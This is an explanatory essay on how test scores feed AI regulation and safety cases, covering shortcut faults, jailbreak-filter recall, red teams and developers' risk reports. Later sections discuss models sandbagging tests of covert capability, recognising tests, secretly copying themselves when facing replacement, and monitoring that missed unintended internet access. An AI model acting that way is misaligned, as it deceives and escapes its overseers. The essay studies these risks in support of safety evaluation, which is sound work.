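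In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor with access to a model and its training data could look for shortcuts, but the deadlines don't require anyone to do so.

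| Rule | Legally binding? | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and STARD-AI | No, though journals can insist on them | They mainly require authors to report what they did |
| Model cards | No | Results by group, with the groups left to the developer |
| FDA clearance by the usual route | Yes | Evidence that the device is equivalent to an existing one, but no forward-looking trial |
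| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| EU code of practice | No, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Rigorous evaluation, with the design largely left to the company |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Yes, for large developers | Published summaries of risk assessments, with no set test |
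| White House deadlines | No, they implement a voluntary accord | Auditors and internal controls, with no set test |

### Would the rules have exposed the known faults?

Some of these rules are newer than the faults they might have caught. The next table therefore assumes developers had followed all of them, and lists the item that comes closest to catching each fault.

| Case | Closest item | What developers would have had to disclose |
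|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia at two hospitals | TRIPOD+AI, cases from each data source | The hospitals' very different pneumonia rates |
| COVID-19 X-rays | TRIPOD+AI, cases from each data source | All positives came from one collection and all negatives from another |
| Collapsed lungs with chest drains | TRIPOD+AI, treatments received | The share of patients with a drain, if anyone had recorded it |
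| Inference questions answerable from one sentence | None | Nothing that reveals the fault |
| Filters for harmful prompts | None | The names of the datasets, on a model card, but not necessarily that many held only one kind of prompt |

In the first two cases, the required counts would have been enough to reveal the danger without any further experiment. Suppose the data come from two hospitals. Let a be the share of all positive cases that come from the hospital with the higher rate of illness, and b the share of all negative cases that come from the other. A rule that knows only the hospital then has an AUC of

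(a + b) / 2

If a is 90% and b is 80%, the hospital-only AUC is 0.85. In the COVID-19 data both shares are 100%, so it is 1. A reader who sees a network's AUC of 0.93 beside a hospital-only AUC of 0.85 can tell that the network's score may depend little on the lungs. The counts don't prove that the network used the hospital. Zech and colleagues needed an experiment with different rates of illness to establish that.

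The same requirement would work for harmful prompts. Most of Fomin's datasets contained only one kind of prompt, and a table with two counts per dataset would make that obvious. But TRIPOD+AI applies to health care, and no comparable standard binds the makers of guard classifiers. Even under the EU code, which requires external validity, a company could argue that cross-validation on many datasets was sufficient.

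Chest drains are harder to cover with a reporting standard, because the network's developers would first have to notice them. TRIPOD+AI requires details of treatments only where they are relevant, so authors who had not thought of drains could honestly leave them out. Even if a paper reported the share of patients with drains, readers still wouldn't know how well the network performed on patients without them.

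Counts by source would not have helped with the inference data, since the same workers wrote hypotheses for all three labels. The checklist from Bean and colleagues comes closest to a remedy. In it, they tell benchmark makers to investigate whether models' errors correlate with something other than the intended property. A partial-input baseline would be one way to start, but the checklist doesn't include one, and following the checklist is voluntary.

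Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose stricter standards in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*. They want explicit checks for confounders and leakage to be a default requirement in their field. They also recommend testing on data from laboratories left out of training, and reporting results by subgroup and by difficulty. They use an invented example to show why difficulty matters. One method is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, while a second is right on 99% and 60%. If the first is tested mostly on easy cases and the second mostly on hard ones, the weaker method appears better, with an overall score of 90.5% against 63.9%. These rules would cover the pneumonia and harmful-prompt cases well, but they are recommendations to authors, reviewers and editors, with no legal force.

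### How well developers comply

Authors only partly follow the medical checklists. Compliance with CLAIM averages 63%, according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026). *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* (2024) found that 23 studies of AI for eye disease reported an average of 23.7 of 36 items drawn from several standards. Even full compliance would not mean that anyone had tested for a shortcut, since a paper can satisfy CLAIM by stating that it used no outside data.

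Official recommendations may help somewhat. The FDA published recommendations on transparency and on monitoring bias in 2021. Lin and colleagues found a bias assessment in the summaries of 2.5% of devices cleared before that year and 19.3% of those cleared during or after it. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4% over the same period. The recommendations can't fully explain the rise in bias assessments, because interest in biased algorithms was growing anyway.

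Gaps in reporting may also indicate problems with the product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Companies that document their tests badly may also be careless in other ways, so better reporting alone might not prevent recalls.

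## Using a score in a safety case for deployment

A safety case is a written argument from test results to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use, set out so that other people can check each step. It is necessary because even a fully documented test doesn't show on its own whether the system is safe enough.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this pump will not flood the plant room". Engineers break that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and a defeater is a reason it might not. If the pump ran for 1,000 hours in a dry workshop, one defeater is that the plant room is damp. The engineers can run the pump in a damp room, narrow the claim to dry rooms, or withdraw it.

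Safety cases spread from the British nuclear industry to aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings. British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore installations. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in the most common notation for such diagrams.

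A safety case can also become a formality that approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan call this "paper safety" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan.

### Proposals for AI

Buhl and colleagues list four parts of a safety case for an advanced AI system: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The scope is easy to neglect when the evidence is a score, because a number such as 99% looks the same whether someone quotes it inside or outside that scope.

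*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that a system is safe. The first three are that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safety measures are strong enough to prevent one, and that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. The fourth, which developers might use for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

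Inability is the easiest of these to argue from test scores, since a model that fails easy hacking tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They also wrote that a complete safety case, covering every risk over a system's lifetime, did not seem feasible at the time.

The strongest models have since become too capable for an inability argument about hacking. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 relies on safeguards instead. Classifiers detect cyber requests to Fable 5 and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. If the classifiers miss an attacker's request, Fable 5 handles it, so the argument depends on how often they miss.

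### An example for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches weaknesses daily. The main claim is that these safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

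To support it, specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long it takes. The next step converts that time into risk:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is a novice's chance of causing the harm after working with the assistant for time t without safeguards, and p_post(t) is the chance with safeguards. The novice needs r answers and would get Q per day without safeguards, while E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. A novice who needs 100 answers and could get five a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days with safeguards as after 20 days without them.

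Many people would give up before then, so the model also estimates how long they would persist. The expected annual harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that releasing it adds.

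This calculation does not use the classifier's recall. If finding enough successful attacks takes months, a filter could be adequate even though it misses one attack in five. Publishing one attack that gets through could make a filter useless even if it misses only one in 200.

The developer also commits to keep red-teaming after release and to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In a simulation with example figures, a jailbreak defeated every safeguard at once, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month would have been soon enough. A month would be too slow if harm took only days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case does not suit such threats. They also describe the simulation as a toy model with very uncertain parameters.

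Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement. It is the only support given for the claim that the test requests represent what real misusers would ask, so an unrepresentative set could go unnoticed. To support the claim that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use, Clymer and colleagues argue that language models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. This is weaker evidence now that models recognise tests more often. They also argue that a model with bad goals would be unlikely to want to help novices cause harm, which doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise tests.

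### From a score of 99.5% to a claim about safety

Suppose a company wants to claim that "the input filter stops attempts to obtain dangerous help". Its evidence is the held-in score that Fomin reports for a probe on Mosscap, a dataset that contains only attacks, so accuracy on it is the same as recall. Fomin also tested a version of the probe trained without Mosscap. The last column is a calculation that assumes an attacker's ten attempts are independent:

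| Training data | Test prompts | Attacks caught | Missed per 1,000 | Chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 5 | 5% |
| Leaves Mosscap out | 10,114 | 79.4% | 206 | 90% |

The first estimate comes from the dataset's official test set, and the second comes from a separate, smaller pool. The sampling margins are about 0.1 and 0.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 20 percentage points. But one pool may contain harder attacks than the other, so leaving out the dataset may not account for the whole gap. Testing both versions of the probe on the same prompts would show whether it does.

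The company would presumably deploy the version trained on Mosscap, which should catch nearly all attacks that resemble Mosscap's. The 206 is a better guide to how the deployed filter would perform on attacks that differ from its training data as much as Mosscap's differed from the other version's.

Getting from 99.5% to the company's claim takes at least six steps, and each has a defeater:

| Step in the argument | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
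|---|---|---|
| The filter catches 99.5% of attacks like those in the test | Near-copies of training prompts or wrong labels distorted the score | A search for duplicates and a check of the labels |
| It catches about as many attacks from unfamiliar sources | It learned to recognise the source | Tests on left-out sources, and contrast pairs |
| It catches requests for dangerous help | The test attacks ask for a password | Requests written by specialists in each danger |
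| It catches attacks by people trying to evade it | The people who wrote the test attacks had never seen this filter | A skilled red team that knows how the filter works |
| It works in the product as it did in the test | Some traffic bypasses it, or the company changed the threshold | Test prompts sent through every route to the model |
| Blocking these prompts keeps dangerous help from people | They try again, or split a request into harmless-looking parts | The time people need to get complete answers |

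The left-out score is already evidence against the claim that the filter works on unfamiliar sources. Contrast pairs could show whether the filter relies on a particular word, such as "password".

Even a better score on Mosscap, which tests whether a chatbot can be made to reveal a password, would not show that a filter stops people from getting instructions for a weapon. Fomin's results for plain harmful requests are closer to the company's claim. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the probe caught 69.7% of these requests. LlamaGuard, a guard model built for such requests, caught 97.4% of them but only 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information. A company could therefore get a very misleading result if it tested either filter on a different kind of attack from the one its claim covers.

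To test the filter against people trying to evade it, the company needs a red team as capable as the attackers it expects. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards and pays them well for success. Kaur adds a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, on which the team must show it can succeed. For a filter, the equivalent would be a deliberately weakened version. If the team can't get past the weakened version either, its failure against the real filter is poor evidence that the real filter is strong.

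The threshold matters because companies tend to raise it when users complain about false alarms. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, and the share of extraction attempts caught fell from 79.2% to 68.7%. Recall measured at the lower threshold would then overstate the share of attempts the deployed probe catches.

A filter can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 contractors had access without these classifiers, though the report doesn't establish that any of them sought dangerous help. No test of the classifiers themselves could have revealed the gap,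 but sending a known harmful prompt through each platform could have.

### What to settle before the test

A company that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can always find one that the filter meets. Before testing, the company should therefore fix the filter's version and threshold, the sources to leave out, the kinds of harm to cover, the lowest acceptable recall for each, and the highest acceptable false-positive rate. It should also decide what to do if the filter fails, and reserve another left-out source for testing a retrained version.

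For tests of whether a model produces harmful output, Kaur derives the pass mark from the cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe were O₀ before the test. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies those odds by

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

or less. If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of half that size, the developer then needs 915 independent prompts with no harmful output. At 0.1% it needs 9,204, and at 0.01% it needs 92,097.

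The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the prompts are not independent. Counting them as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### Narrowing the claim and reopening the case

When a test is missing, the company can still make a claim, but it has to be a smaller one:

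| Missing evidence | Narrower claim |
|---|---|
| Left-out sources | The filter catches attacks from the collections it trained on |
| Requests for dangerous help | The filter catches attempts to extract a password |
| A red team | The filter catches attacks written without knowledge of it |
| A check of every route | The filter works on the routes where the company tested it |

If all four are missing, the company can still say that its filter catches 99.5% of password-extraction attempts like those in Mosscap, at the tested threshold. But that result doesn't justify releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. The company then has to gather more evidence, add other safeguards or restrict the release. For example, Anthropic has let some users it vets individually work without its output classifiers, so the case for safety there depends on trusting those users instead of the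 filter.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to require this kind of reasoning for systems that make important decisions about people. In their "Validity Case", an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence fails, the institution has to permit a narrower use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. In their example, software's good agreement with eye specialists supports using it to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, but using it to decide who gets treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence.

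A safety case that was sound at release can become unsound later, so it should state in advance which findings would reopen it. Anthropic looks for such findings by reviewing traffic afterwards with stronger classifiers, rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and having contractors watch public forums and black markets.

Suppose the safety case relies on the filter missing no more than 2% of attacks. Each week, the company could collect 500 new attacks from sources not used in training and run them through the live product. If the miss rate is within that limit, the company should expect at most about ten misses. Twenty or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks, so twenty is a reasonable trigger. A filter that missed 20.6% of the attacks would let about 103 through in the first week.

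Some events should reopen the safety case regardless of how many misses have been counted. These include a published jailbreak that works on most requests, the discovery of traffic that bypasses the filter, a change to the filter or its threshold, and a switch to a more capable model behind the filter. A more capable model matters even if the filter is unchanged, because each miss could do more harm.

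### Can tests of a finished model carry the argument?

Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, arguing that developers can calculate which claims a clean result supports. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, its developer can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 59% of the time.

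Kaur doesn't treat this calculation as a complete safety case, since it gives the weight of only one piece of evidence. Applying the result beyond the test also assumes that the model learned more than the wording of the test prompts, and that assumption is false if the model relies on a shortcut. For harms too rare for any benchmark of practical size to detect, Kaur wants developers to state that a clean result can't establish safety and to present other evidence.

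Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to building a safety case around tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They would first identify hazards, then remove or reduce each one during design, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. The imaginary company makes the same mistake if it presents its 99.5% score as evidence that "the filter stops attempts" without explaining why the score supports that claim.

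The objection is especially strong when the fault is a shortcut. A developer who pools single-class datasets like Fomin's could record those datasets as a hazard before training and look for harmless prompts written in the same style as the attacks.

But careful development can't replace testing here. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, but nobody can yet predict from a training set which features a network will learn. Balancing the attacks and harmless prompts in Fomin's data seems sensible, but it did not improve accuracy on left-out datasets. Without that test, a developer might well have listed the balancing as a successful precaution. A convincing case for a filter therefore needs both a record of how the developer tried to prevent shortcuts and a test that could show the attempt had failed.

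### Questions about behaviour and behaviour itself

The gap between score and claim can be even wider for tests of a model's conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation and ask a language model what it would do. One such test asks the model to choose, as a babysitter, between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. But developers increasingly deploy models as agents, using surrounding software called a scaffold that lets the model read files, run programs and send messages.

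To draw conclusions about an agent from questionnaire answers, we must assume that the answers predict what the model does inside a scaffold and that its behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the problem with the first assumption using a model that learns it is about to be replaced. A questionnaire states this outright and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive a stream of chat messages, emails and documents, including one cheerful email that mentions an update. Nobody would suggest that the agent copy itself, and it could take many other actions.

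They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that it is an open empirical question whether answers predict an agent's behaviour. A developer could test this by giving the same model the questionnaire and a working version of each situation, then comparing the results. Until someone tests the model concerned this way, its questionnaire score supports only a claim about what the model says it would do.

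Two of the guard models in Fomin's comparison, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, cannot take in descriptions of the tools an agent uses, so Fomin could not test them on attacks aimed at agents. If a company gives its chatbot access to email and a web browser, a safety case that relied on either model as a filter would no longer cover the product.

### Doubts about safety cases as such

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but doubts that asking for safety cases will achieve this. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) argues that researchers who set out to write a safety case will look for reasons to think a model is safe. The pressure to do so is greater if the company would release the model anyway. Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports instead and have independent experts review them. These reports would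 collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views.

Greenblatt also presents the main counterargument. If a company can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it, its report may contain no compelling sign of danger, and people will take that as permission to proceed. Under a safety case, the same lack of evidence would count against release. Greenblatt replies that companies would probably write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not stop them.

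Listing defeaters reduces the first problem because the authors must write down what could be wrong, but they may still leave out the awkward ones. An outside reviewer who can add to the list would help more. Greenblatt allows for a similar arrangement, in which a risk report includes both a safety case and criticism of it.

### How a developer's risk report uses scores

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report resembles that combination. It collects evidence and discloses failures, such as the months without classifiers, and it uses numbered claims to argue for a level of risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the claims about misaligned models, which pursue things their makers would consider wrong.

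The first claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Test scores support it, because the models do badly when evaluators ask them to disguise their actions or to reason without writing their thoughts down. Several later claims depend on this one, including the claim that serious misalignment would probably show up in testing and monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. Together the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rates it as low rather than very low to allow for uncertainty about the argument.

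Mowshowitz mostly agrees with the rating but disputes parts of the reasoning. A model with covert capabilities might recognise the tests for them and do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz also doubts that monitoring would catch a serious problem, because Anthropic did not notice that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. It found out only when it reviewed past runs after the incidents at OpenAI.

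Scores become less useful as evidence of limited ability when models reach the top of the scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic report that covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A developer can't use such a test to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, since the two could get the same score even if the new model were more dangerous.

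In its outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found a related weakness in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons. The newest automated test of whether a model could replace expert weapons researchers apparently dates from May 2026, before Mythos 5.1 existed. MCNAIR recommends new tests developed with outside groups, more tests with human participants, and independent risk assessments.

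In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluator METR assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, on the danger of AI taking over AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. More accurate scores would not have fixed that, because the claim they supported left out part of the danger.
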